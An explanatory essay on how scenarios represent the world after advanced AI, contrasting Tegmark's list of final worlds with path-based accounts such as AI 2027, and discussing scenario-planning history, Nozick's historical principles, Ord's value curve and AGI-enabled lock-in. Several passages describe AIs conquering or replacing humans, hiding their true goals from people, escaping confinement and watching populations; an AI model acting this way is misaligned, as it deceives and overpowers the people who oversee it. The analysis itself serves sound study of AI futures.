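# Final outcomes and branching paths: two ways to represent the world after advanced AI

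## Two ways to describe what comes after advanced AI

Writing about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. Some authors describe the worlds that might exist once AI systems far exceed human abilities. Others describe how one development might lead to the next, starting from the present, and where events could go either way. Both kinds of text are called "scenarios", although they give readers quite different information.

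The best-known list of worlds is in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). He describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios, some in which people have built superintelligence (an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) and others in which they have failed or refused to build it. The scenarios range from peaceful coexistence to human extinction. Tegmark gives no dates for them and says little about how they would come about.

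*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach. It tells a month-by-month story in which companies and governments react to one another's moves, and it splits into two endings late in the story. Readers learn a good deal about who decides what and when, but see only two of the possible outcomes.

### States, paths and branch points

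A *state* is a description of the world at one time in terms of a chosen set of features. For a football match, the features might be the score, the minute and the number of players on each side. Without the number of players, a team with ten men would look the same as a team at full strength. For the world after advanced AI, the usual features are who holds power and whether humans are alive.

A *path* is a sequence of states and events, such as an early goal, an equaliser, a sending-off and a late winner. An *end-state list* is a set of possible final worlds, described without the steps that lead to them. For the match, the list is home win, away win and draw. A *dated snapshot* describes the world at a named date without claiming that it will stay that way. The half-time score is an example. A *branch point* is a moment when more than one continuation is possible and the difference matters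 for what follows. A penalty at 1–1 with five minutes left is a branch point, but a throw-in near the halfway line usually isn't, because which side gets the ball there rarely matters for the rest of the match.

Whether the path to an outcome matters depends partly on how someone plans to use the information. For example, two matches can both finish 2–1 even though one winner led throughout and the other came from behind. This difference is irrelevant to the league table, because points depend only on the result, but a coach preparing for next week would want to know about it.

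The match is also an easy case because everyone agrees when it is over and three results cover every possibility. Neither is true of the world after superintelligence. To call a future world final is to make a claim about all the centuries after it, and that claim needs a separate argument.

### How planners came to use "scenario" for both

The distinction predates the debate about AI by decades. It goes back to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Millett (2009) writes that Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some of them desirable. The word "scenario" came from film and theatre. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) repeat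 an account that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word and Kahn adopted it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events". In their survey *The Field of Scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo explain that such a sequence often highlighted key events, decisions or turning points. Kahn and Wiener called a description of the end state an "alternative future" or an image of the future.

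Kahn and Wiener did not keep strictly to their own rule. Their article in the Daedalus issue *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) describes a "Standard World", the least improbable future they could assemble, and eight variations on it, some more integrated, some more inward-looking, some in greater disarray. In one passage, they describe scenarios as illustrations of these worlds. But they also sort the world's countries by their likely income in the year 2000 and call the resulting picture a "scenario" too. That picture is a snapshot of one year, since they go on to speculate about the decades after 2000. It gives the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991, a population of 350 million. Kahn and Wiener acknowledged the weakness of describing a whole period by one theme. They expected the real world to alternate between themes or see them in open conflict.

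Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, made the larger change. They approached Kahn to find out whether companies could use scenarios as the military did. Wilson's team then wrote four alternative futures for the American consumer market by 1980, and Wack's team wrote two for international oil to the year 2000. Millett reports that in doing so, both men changed the basic definition of a scenario, which had been a sequence of events running from the present to the future and became an alternative future state, whatever steps produced it.

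Millett learned much of this history from conversations with Wilson and with Shell planners, so it is partly the participants' own account. Earlier usage was probably less uniform than his account suggests. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* describes crisis exercises, most of them developed at RAND, in which a "scenario" was also a state, but the one players faced at the start rather than a final outcome.

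According to Millett, Wack wanted scenarios because he believed that managers had come to depend on financial and statistical forecasts as on a drug. He hoped that several interpretive stories would make their planning more flexible. This is a good reason to avoid relying on a single forecast, but not a reason to leave out the steps, since several sequences of events would have served the purpose as well as several final states.

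The more likely reason is the user's position. Kahn was writing for a government that could itself start a war, escalate it or back down. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes Kahn's 1965 "escalation ladder", which divides a conflict into seven stages with thresholds between them, so that leaders could think about which acts would worsen a crisis and which would calm it. Such a government needs to know where the decision points are. French planners of the same period had the same need, because they advised a national government on the country's own future. Bertrand de Jouvenel, one of the founders of that planning tradition, told planners to look for "points of fulcrum on which we can exert pressure".

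An oil company has far less influence over the oil market. It can test an investment plan against several possible markets and prefer plans that work in all of them. For that test, the planner needs to know prices and supply in each market, but mostly doesn't need to know how they came about. If this explanation is right, Wilson and Wack dropped the steps because their employers could not do much about them. With AI, governments and AI companies seem to be in a position more like that of Kahn's readers than Wack's.

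States are also much easier to list than paths. The simplest method combines two uncertain factors with two possible values each, which gives four worlds. At the research institute Battelle, Millett worked with a computerised version that used up to 24 "descriptors" (trends, issues or factors relevant to the question), each with two to four possible values at a target year. Experts estimated how likely each value was and how much it would raise or lower the chances of the others, and the software then found consistent combinations.

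If each of 24 descriptors can take only two values, there are 2²⁴ possible combinations, or about 16.8 million. If all 24 descriptors change exactly once before the target year, they can do so in 24! different orders, or roughly 6 × 10²³, all leading to the same final combination. Battelle's planners did not have to consider these orders because they asked only which values would hold at the target date.

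Even so, scenarios came to include the steps again. Peter Schwartz learned the method at SRI International, a research institute that worked closely with Shell's planners, and then at Shell itself. He popularised a five-stage procedure whose last stage, according to Goeminne and Mutombo, often consists of writing narratives with a plausible sequence of events. By 2003 Shell was defining a scenario as a story with significant events, main actors and motives. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had defined it as a description of "a possible future state of the world". The U.S. Climate Change Science Program prints both definitions in the same box.

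Spaniol and Rowland tried to measure how far the field agreed. They searched a library of texts on scenario planning for phrases such as "a scenario is", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words in them. "Story" occurs 18 times, "event" 17 times and "state" 12 times. A word count is crude and cannot show what each writer meant by "state", but it gives no sign that one sense had replaced the other.

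### Classifying scenarios by form and by question

Philip van Notten and colleagues (2003) proposed fourteen characteristics for classifying scenarios, one of which, "temporal nature", is the distinction between path and state. Hughes reports their terms as "chain" for a path and "snapshot" for a state. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) reproduces the scheme in a table that has "clean" in place of "chain", almost certainly a misprint. The paper's own terms are "end state" or "day in the life" scenarios for descriptions of a future situation, and "chain" scenarios or "future histories" for accounts of how it came about.

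"End state" has a weaker meaning in corporate planning than in discussions of AI. The General Electric team's end state was set in 1980 because its planning period ended then, although the consumer market would keep changing. Most corporate end states therefore describe conditions at a particular date. Tegmark means at least some of his worlds to last, such as the one in which a surveillance state permanently stops people from building superintelligence.

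Van Notten and colleagues treat the direction of reasoning as a separate characteristic. An author can start from the present and work forwards, or fix a future situation and work backwards to what would have to happen first, which planners call "backcasting". Backcasting combines the two forms, since it starts with a description of a future world and produces a path to it.

A different classification sorts studies of the future by what the user wants to know. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) use three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how can a specific target be reached? They note that "scenario" can mean a description of a future state or of a development. They also apply the word to predictive studies because many practitioners already do, although Kahn and Wiener would have rejected that use. Each question has two types of scenario, which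 Goeminne and Mutombo describe in detail.

| Question | Type | What the planner takes as given | What the planner works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Forecast | The most likely development unfolds | Its result |
| What will happen? | What-if | One or more specified events in the near future | What follows if they occur |
| What can happen? | External | The user cannot control the main factors | A range of developments to test plans against |
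| What can happen? | Strategic | The user acts in a certain way | A range of possible consequences |
| How can a target be reached? | Preserving | The target and the present structure of society | Efficient adjustments |
| How can a target be reached? | Transforming | The target, which the present structure blocks | The break with current trends that would reach it |

The what-if type is closest to the idea of a branch point, because it is in effect a group of forecasts that diverge at one specified event. *AI 2027* has a similar structure, with one story up to a decision and two continuations after it. The external type, which suits an oil company, can consist of snapshots alone.

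Tegmark's twelve worlds mainly answer "what can happen?". They also help readers start on the third question, because Tegmark presents them partly so that readers can work out which future they would want. A list suits this purpose because people can compare worlds, find where they disagree, and rule some out without settling how likely any world is or what would bring it about. But the list doesn't give the steps for reaching a chosen world or avoiding another.

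This raises two questions. What does a list of final worlds miss that matters for understanding the future of AI, and do models of paths better help someone decide what to do? Answering the first does not settle the second, because a path contains more information than its final state but also more that can be wrong. A decision-maker who trusts a detailed but mistaken path may do worse than one who has only the list.

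## What a list of final worlds records and leaves out

To make an end-state list, an author chooses features of the final world, gives each a few possible values, and treats each combination that could occur as one entry, or *cell*. On the strictest definition, the cells are exhaustive (every possible final world falls into at least one) and exclusive (none falls into more than one). For a football match, home win, away win and draw meet both conditions.

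The smallest useful list of worlds after advanced AI uses two yes-or-no features, whether superintelligence exists and whether any humans are alive. These give four cells, and every possible world falls into exactly one. But four cells are too few for most readers, because a world where an AI looks after people well falls in the same cell as one where it keeps them in cages.

Tegmark (2017) makes finer distinctions in *Life 3.0*, with twelve scenarios that he says are not exhaustive but were chosen "to span the spectrum of possibilities". The table below sorts them by the two features and draws on short definitions from *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written as a guide to the book. A "cyborg" here is a human with machine parts, and an "upload" is a human mind running as software.

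| Scenario | Who exists | Description | What the description names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans and superintelligence | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and AIs | A state |
| Benevolent Dictator | Humans and superintelligence | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | A state |
| Protector God | Humans and superintelligence | A hidden AI improves people's lives while they feel in control | A state |
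| Enslaved God | Humans and superintelligence | Humans confine an AI and use the technology it invents | A state |
| Zookeeper | Humans and superintelligence | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | A state |
| Gatekeeper | Humans and superintelligence | An AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence | A change that never happens |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans only | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without property on a guaranteed income | A state |
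| 1984 | Humans only | A surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research | A change that never happens |
| Reversion | Humans only | Society goes back to pre-technological life | A process |
| Conquerors | Superintelligence only | AIs take control and get rid of humans | An event |
| Descendants | Superintelligence only | AIs gradually replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | A process |
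| Self-destruction | Neither | Humans wipe themselves out before anyone builds superintelligence | An event |

A description names a state if someone could tell that it fits by inspecting the final world, without records or other traces of its past. Six of the twelve descriptions pass this test. A description that passes can still leave out things that matter. Tegmark points out that Enslaved God could be either a world free of disease and poverty or a brutal tyranny, depending on who controls the AI.

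### The hard cases

Conquerors and Descendants fail the test. In Conquerors, AIs see humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and kill them all, probably by a method the victims wouldn't understand. In Descendants, every human can have a robot child that learns from them and adopts their values. A worldwide one-child policy shrinks the human population, and the last people die feeling fortunate. Both worlds end with AIs and no humans. Tegmark concedes that the two are "remarkably similar in the grand scheme of things", and that the only difference over the following billions of years is how the last human generations fared.

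Tegmark separates these futures by whether humanity's end is violent or gentle, not by what the AIs go on to do. He allows that conquerors might build a civilisation people would have admired, or might turn the planet into paper clips. He also worries that the robot children might be hiding a paper-clip plan of their own until their parents are dead. Either kind of end could therefore come before a worthwhile civilisation or a worthless one. Sorting strictly by final state would instead group the futures by whether the resulting civilisation was worthwhile.

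Self-destruction covers many events, including accidental nuclear war, an engineered virus, swarms of armed drones, and a failure to develop technology that would protect people from asteroids and a warming Sun. Each leaves a planet with no humans and no superintelligence.

In Reversion, the final world is a farming society with early medieval technology. Conn's definition compares it to the Amish, which suggests that people chose a simple life. But in Tegmark's full story, a small team called the Omegas has already taken over the world with the help of its superintelligent AI, Prometheus. An engineered pandemic then cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows any science. Robots raze the cities, and a nuclear explosion destroys Prometheus and the last of the robots. A reader who likes the farming society might not accept how it came about.

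Another difficulty with Gatekeeper and 1984 is that their definitions refer to something that doesn't happen. Someone inspecting either world could find the monitoring equipment, but to conclude that it was preventing superintelligence, they would also need to know what people would build without it. Like 1984, Egalitarian Utopia has no superintelligence, but Tegmark attributes this to a lack of incentives. The two worlds differ partly in what would happen if somebody tried to build one.

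Gatekeeper also shows that the list of twelve leaves out a possible world that the four-cell list includes. Tegmark notes that this AI wouldn't stop humans from driving themselves extinct. If they did, the AI would be alone on Earth, but the scenarios in which AI conquers or replaces humans wouldn't fit. Self-destruction wouldn't fit either, because it requires that nobody ever built a superintelligence.

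Half of the twelve entries in Tegmark's list therefore depend on more than the final state. Four depend on what happened earlier and two on what would otherwise happen later. This is reasonable, because most people care whether AIs murdered the last humans or comforted them, and a list that merged the two cases would hide that difference. But it is less obvious why the difference matters once the outcome is the same.

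### Whether the route matters in itself

Political philosophers have faced the same problem with property. In *Distributive Justice*, part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) distinguished two ways of judging who owns what. We apply an *end-state principle* if we consider only the distribution, such as how equal it is or how much happiness it produces, and a *historical principle* if we also consider how it came about.

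Suppose a man has a watch that used to belong to his neighbour. He is entitled to it if the neighbour gave it to him, but not if he stole it, even though the same man has the same watch in both cases. Nozick adds that a thief can't defend himself by saying that his victims *could* have given him the goods, because what counts is what actually happened. On Nozick's view, whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is just, and theft, fraud and enslavement are not just steps.

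Nozick was writing about property, so applying his test to human extinction stretches it, but the results are clear. Conquerors fails, and the AIs couldn't excuse themselves by arguing that humans might have died out voluntarily. Descendants does better in some versions. If someone enforces the one-child policy against people who want more children, that step is not voluntary. If the robot children only pretend to share their parents' values, they commit a kind of fraud. Tegmark also mentions a version without coercion, in which people with full and entertaining lives have too few children to replace themselves. A follower of Nozick could most easily accept that version, provided the AIs are honest.

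The distinction also helps clarify arguments for replacement. Tegmark reports that some people, angry at how humans treat one another and other living beings, hope for a successor that is "more intelligent and deserving". Intelligence is a fact about the present, and Nozick uses distribution by IQ as an example of a principle that isn't historical. But whether a successor is deserving depends on what it has done.

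The boundary is sometimes less clear than this. In *Nozick*, Schmidtz (2012) observes that Nozick begins with two categories, historical and patterned principles, and ends with at least three that are hard to keep separate. For instance, rewarding people by moral merit both takes account of the past and imposes a fixed pattern on the result.

### Value added up over time

Someone who rejects all historical principles can still prefer Descendants because the last humans have better lives in it. They only have to think that every period counts, not just the final one. Beckstead (2013) argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that the general trajectory along which humanity's descendants develop matters most in expectation. Toby Ord later gave this idea a mathematical form.

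In Ord's *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, *v*(*t*) stands for the value of humanity per year at time *t*. For a classical utilitarian, this is all the happiness at that time minus all the suffering. If humanity's future runs from the present (time 0) to an end point τ, its total value is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t*

This equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. The formula works only if value can be added up and each part of it belongs to a particular time. It therefore can't express some views, such as ranking futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

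Ord's curve concerns humanity, so using it to compare Conquerors with Descendants means counting the value of an AI civilisation too. How much the treatment of the last humans matters to the comparison depends heavily on that value. Suppose the first 100 years are worth 1 unit a year in Descendants and nothing in Conquerors, and the same AI civilisation follows in both, worth 1 unit a year for a million years. The totals are 1,000,100 and 1,000,000, so treating the last humans well adds only 0.01%. If instead the AIs are not conscious and their civilisation is worth nothing, the totals are 100 and 0, and Descendants has some value while Conquerors has none, solely because of how the last humans are treated.

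An end-state list also leaves out the speed of progress, which can change a future's total value. If humanity reaches every stage of its trajectory one year sooner, it skips a year at today's level of value, *v*(0). If an outside event such as the death of the Sun fixes the end date, humanity also gains a year at the final level, *v*(τ). Ord shows that the total then changes by about *v*(τ) − *v*(0), provided that value changes slowly around both dates. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, the end may also come a year sooner, in which case there is no extra year and the total changes by about −*v*(0). Faster progress is an improvement in the first case if the final level is higher than today's, and a loss in the second if life today has positive value overall. The list would put all these futures in the same cell because they finish in much the same condition.

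Nozick would not have called Ord's approach historical. He argued that applying an end-state principle to a series of moments instead of one changes nothing important, because the principle still ignores how people came to be entitled to what they have. If *v*(*t*) measures only happiness, robot children who deceive their parents perfectly produce the same curve as honest ones. Ord's framework can also count other goods, such as knowledge, so a user could treat the deception as a loss. But Ord accepts that the framework does not cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules.

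### Putting the history into the state

A sufficiently detailed description of the final world will often include traces of its history, such as archives, memories and ruins. AIs that had conquered the Earth, for example, would presumably know that they had. A defender of end-state lists can therefore reply that such a description already includes the history. But traces can disappear. The government in 1984 deletes the idea of superintelligence from the official records, and the robots in Reversion remove what remains of modern technology. Erasing the evidence of an event doesn't change whether it happened, so surviving traces are not enough for someone who thinks that history matters.

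A list of final worlds can always record how each world came about if each final state is defined to include everything that led up to it. But it then becomes a list of paths, and it would be too long for anyone to read because histories far outnumber final states. The 24 descriptors at Battelle, for example, could change in 24! different orders.

A practical compromise is to add only the history that matters. Adding one feature, whether humans consented to their replacement, is enough to separate Conquerors from the voluntary version of Descendants. But choosing which past events to include still requires thinking about how the world might reach each outcome.

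### A snapshot of 2030

A list of lasting outcomes can look much like a set of scenarios for a particular date, but the two mean different things. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five situations that the country might face in 2030, so that civil servants can test policies against them.

For an earlier set in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertain factors with two extreme values each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six "critical uncertainties": AI capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a score from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. Only five of these have a full narrative, so the set is not meant to be exhaustive.

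AI progress slows in two of the narratives, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth, where humans stay involved in most tasks, and in Transformation Economy, where they mostly don't. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and AI systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems.

The snapshots also contain some history. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and in both, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, it slows because of limited computing power, limited data and the limits of current AI designs. In Open Frontier, it slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. A minister would probably respond differently to a data shortage than to a conflict, even though the capability score is the same.

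The Government Office for Science also says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. This is reasonable for snapshots. Each narrative ends with an outlook to 2040, and the one for Slow Burn includes a possible late breakthrough that catches institutions off guard. Permanent outcomes can't overlap as freely, since humans can't be both alive and permanently extinct, though this doesn't settle whether Tegmark's worlds would last. The probabilities of overlapping scenarios don't simply add up to 100%, and the Office doesn't estimate likelihoods.

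The scenarios also deliberately omit any policy response by the UK government. This lets departments add their own policy and consider how it would perform in each scenario. The harms in Take-Off are therefore not a forecast of what would happen if the UK tried to prevent them.

Finally, snapshots go out of date. The Government Office for Science published its first set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, because AI and world politics had changed so much since 2023. Tegmark's list has needed no such revision, but hardly anything that has happened since 2017 could have been evidence against it.

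### What lists do well

A list helps readers discover their own preferences by setting similar worlds side by side. Benevolent Dictator and Protector God both have a powerful AI that tries to make people happy, but only in the second do people feel in charge of their own lives. By choosing between them, readers learn how much they value that feeling compared with comfort. Because Conquerors and Descendants share a final state, comparing them helps readers see how much the treatment of the last generation of humans matters to them.

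*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked the public which scenario they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence, and who should control it, among other questions. The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents, who chose to take part, so their answers can't stand for public opinion in general. Tegmark found no consensus among his friends and colleagues, and people who liked a scenario usually found something in it that bothered them.

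Lists also widen the range of outcomes under discussion. A writer who works forward from current events might never think of Zookeeper. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 outcomes on a chart by how much control humans keep and how well they fare, and adds eight routes to an AI takeover as a separate layer. The separate layer avoids some of the mixing of outcomes and routes in Tegmark's list. Readers can also look at an empty area on such a chart and ask whether the worlds there are impossible or nobody has thought of them yet.

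Lists are also short. Conn's guide covers all twelve worlds in a few hundred words, and readers can compare them without relying on a possibly mistaken theory of how each one would come about.

### Likelihoods, starting points and decisions

A list of final worlds does not show how likely each one is, but readers can easily mistake the share of entries with a given outcome for its probability. Globaia comments that most of its scenarios involve surrendering control, which describes the chart and not the chance of losing control. Humans are extinct in three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, or 25%. If he had merged Conquerors and Descendants, the figure would be two in eleven, or 18%, but the danger would be the same.

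Estimating how likely an outcome is means breaking the route to it into steps. Tegmark thinks the annual chance of accidental nuclear war is probably higher than one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such war within 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. But he also reports that most scientists don't expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. The likelihood of Self-destruction by this route therefore also depends on the chance that a war leads to extinction. He says only that this chance isn't large and isn't certain to be zero.

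In the chapter before the list, Tegmark argues that a very fast rise to superintelligence makes a single world power more likely, while a slow rise favours many competitors. The speed of the rise should therefore affect whether Benevolent Dictator, with one ruling AI, or Libertarian Utopia, with many competing ones, is easier to reach. Tegmark also asks questions whose answers will emerge over time: will anyone build human-level AI, how fast will it then improve, and who will control the result? These could be the start of a path model, but he doesn't match each set of answers to one of the twelve worlds.

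The list also leaves out whose decisions lead to one world rather than another, though Tegmark's longer descriptions sometimes include this. Benevolent Dictator, Protector God and Enslaved God can all follow from the story in which the Omegas build Prometheus. If the team hands control to Prometheus and its goal is for humans to flourish, the result could be Benevolent Dictator, or Protector God if Prometheus later hides its existence. If the team keeps control and Prometheus never escapes, the result is Enslaved God. The list presents these worlds as three separate entries, but in the story one small team decides whether to keep control or hand it over.

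## When a state of the world counts as final

To call a state of the world final is to predict that nothing will replace it. The stronger version of this prediction is that the world is in an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves after entering. In football, the result after the final whistle is absorbing. The weaker version is that the world is in a *long-lived state*, which it could leave but probably won't for a long time, like a 4–0 lead with ten minutes to play.

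*Lock-in* is a process that makes some feature of the world, such as its rulers or values, persist for a very long time. *Drift* is movement from one state to another through many small changes, with no single deciding event.

Whether a state is absorbing depends on which features describe it. Human extinction is permanent, unless someone recreates humans, if the feature is whether humans are alive, but it may be temporary if the feature is whether Earth has a civilisation. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill considers a future in which humans die out but most other mammals survive. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, because Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

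Lock-in is also hard to define. Ord's *The Precipice* uses the term for a civilisation whose key aspects are almost impossible to change. That leaves out a dictator who could reform the state at any moment but never wants to, a kind of case MacAskill regards as central. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it as a moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes have a real chance of happening. By that definition, a contest between the United States and China for world dominance could lock something in even if the winner's government later changed completely. A list of final worlds needs a narrower sense, in which the feature itself persists. *What is lock-in?*, an online comparison of definitions, includes one of this kind, which counts a property as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Because such a property could still end, this definition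 describes a long-lived state rather than an absorbing one.

### How long a stable-looking world lasts

The *exit rate* of a state is the probability of leaving it per unit of time. Suppose a state has a constant exit rate of 0.1% a year. Half of the worlds in that state would leave it within about 693 years, and only about 0.0045% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) would remain in it after 10,000 years. The state would still look permanent from inside, because someone who lived in it for 80 years would have less than an 8% chance of seeing it end.

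Now suppose that the rate halves every century, so that it is 0.1% a year in the first century, 0.05% in the second and so on. The risks of all the centuries add up to 10% + 5% + 2.5% + …, which never exceeds 20%. About e^(−0.2), or 82%, of these worlds survive for ever. More generally, if *h*(*t*) is the exit rate at time *t*, the share of worlds still in the state at time *T* is

S(*T*) = exp(−∫₀^*T* *h*(*t*) d*t*)

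Any worlds last for ever only if the exit rate, added up over all future time, has a finite total. A rate can fall towards zero too slowly to meet this condition. For example, the rate 1/(1000 + *t*) also starts at 0.1% a year and reaches 0.05% after 1,000 years, but the surviving share is 1000/(1000 + *t*), which is about 9% after 10,000 years and 0.1% after a million. Similarly, a permanent risk of one in a million a year would, on its own, remove half of the remaining worlds about every 693,000 years.

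An author who calls a world final makes a claim about how its chance of changing into a different state will itself change over time, so evidence that the world is stable when it begins is not enough.

### What Tegmark claims about his worlds

Tegmark's chapter is subtitled "The Next 10,000 Years", and he expects some of his twelve worlds to fail sooner than that, so he does not assume that all of them are permanent.

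Tegmark writes of Libertarian Utopia that it's "not clear that it would be stable and last". He asks why a balance of power between several superintelligences should hold for millennia, when they might merge or the smartest might take over. Even if the AIs respect property rights, they could persuade people to sell their land bit by bit in return for luxury. Humans could then die out within a few millennia as birth rates fall. Egalitarian Utopia might also turn into another scenario, because its people keep inventing things and may eventually invent superintelligence.

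He is most doubtful about versions of Enslaved God in which competing groups each control an AI, which he calls "rather unstable and short-lived". Whoever seems to be ahead has a reason to strike first, and whoever is losing has a reason to loosen the controls on their AI. With only one such AI, the danger develops more slowly. The AI may escape, or its controllers' good intentions may turn into terrible ones over a few generations.

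Short summaries leave out these warnings. Conn's guide repeats the claims that some worlds are permanent, such as progress being "forever stymied" under Gatekeeper, but omits the doubts about whether the other worlds would last. The fair criticism of Tegmark is that his list mixes worlds he thinks could last with worlds he thinks may be temporary, without marking which is which.

He also suggests how a temporary world could become a lasting one. A Gatekeeper AI might let people keep their Egalitarian Utopia "rather indefinitely" by preventing the invention of superintelligence, the most likely way out of that world. This would lower the world's exit rate.

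### How advanced AI could lower the exit rate

History gives little reason to expect very stable societies. Tegmark notes that most organisations fall apart within years or decades, and his best counterexample, the Catholic Church, has lasted two millennia. On his blog Cold Takes, the writer Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he later called this one of the weakest parts of his case and admitted that he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

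Riedel then co-wrote a much fuller argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they don't claim that this is likely. Their argument begins with what has made governments unstable in the past.

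| Cause of change | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A single world power has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China changed their predecessors' ideology | AI systems don't age, and new medicine might stop humans from ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventors run out of major discoveries, or one power becomes too strong for any invention to threaten |
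| Rebellion | Soldiers carry out a coup or decline to stop one | AI systems loyal to the regime replace soldiers and officials |

The importance of these causes is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

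The argument starts with preserving a goal in detail, which writing does badly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store an entire artificial mind that understood the goal and start a new copy whenever a hard case arose. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

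The stored mind then has to survive without damage. Because the mind is digital, the institution can keep several copies and correct each bit by majority vote. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of damage between repairs, and the damage is independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, it is wrong about 4 times in 10 billion. Storing the copies on different continents keeps a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

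The institution also needs workers who carry out the goal. Human officials have their own aims, whereas AI systems might have only the aims their designers gave them. To stop these systems from changing as they learn, the institution could reset them often, give the same decision to many copies, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones.

Finally, the institution must be strong enough that nobody can overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. At the extreme, it could then assign one AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year to watch one person constantly. They report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would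 reduce the yearly cost to between about $290 and $14,600. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution controlled weapons and space travel.

MacAskill goes further and argues that lasting control is fairly likely to begin this century. His main new point is that rulers could achieve it in stages. A world government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

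The arithmetic partly supports him. If the government has a 95% chance of surviving each period, its annual exit rate halves every time the period doubles. It has about a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and a 42% chance of surviving seventeen, or 1.3 million years. But its chance of lasting forever is still zero, because each new period adds another 5% risk. For that chance to be above zero, the periods must also become safer. If the risk halves with each period, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, about 90% of such governments never fall.

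MacAskill's evidence that rulers would try is a list of purges, from the Albigensian Crusade, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 people, to those of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The list is good evidence of motive but not of success, since the Khmer Rouge lost power in under four years. The case for a falling exit rate therefore depends on the new technology.

### Testing the premises

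Natural disasters may set a minimum exit rate. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural causes is about 1 in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. But they argue that a civilisation of AIs would be hardier than ours. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, whereas AIs could run on nuclear power. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so an institution that lasted longer would have to move into space, where it might meet a stronger alien civilisation. "For ever" is therefore too strong, but millions of years would be long enough for most purposes.

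A flaw shared by all the copies is more worrying than an asteroid, because majority voting works only if the copies fail independently. Copies of the same software have the same weaknesses, so an attack that corrupts one could corrupt them all, and the vote would then confirm the error. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the copies may not fail independently when the interference is large or deliberate. They name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because centralised power could make a single hack a worldwide problem.

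The argument assumes dominance at the start, so rivals are a problem for it. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to achieve dominance, since a small lead could become decisive if AI systems rapidly improve themselves. If nobody does, he thinks rivals might sign treaties enforced by AI, or defence might become so much easier than attack that borders stop moving. He acknowledges that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, but thinks distant star systems might be different. This is a weak basis for predicting that the balance will last in a world like Libertarian Utopia, which has many powerful AIs on one planet.

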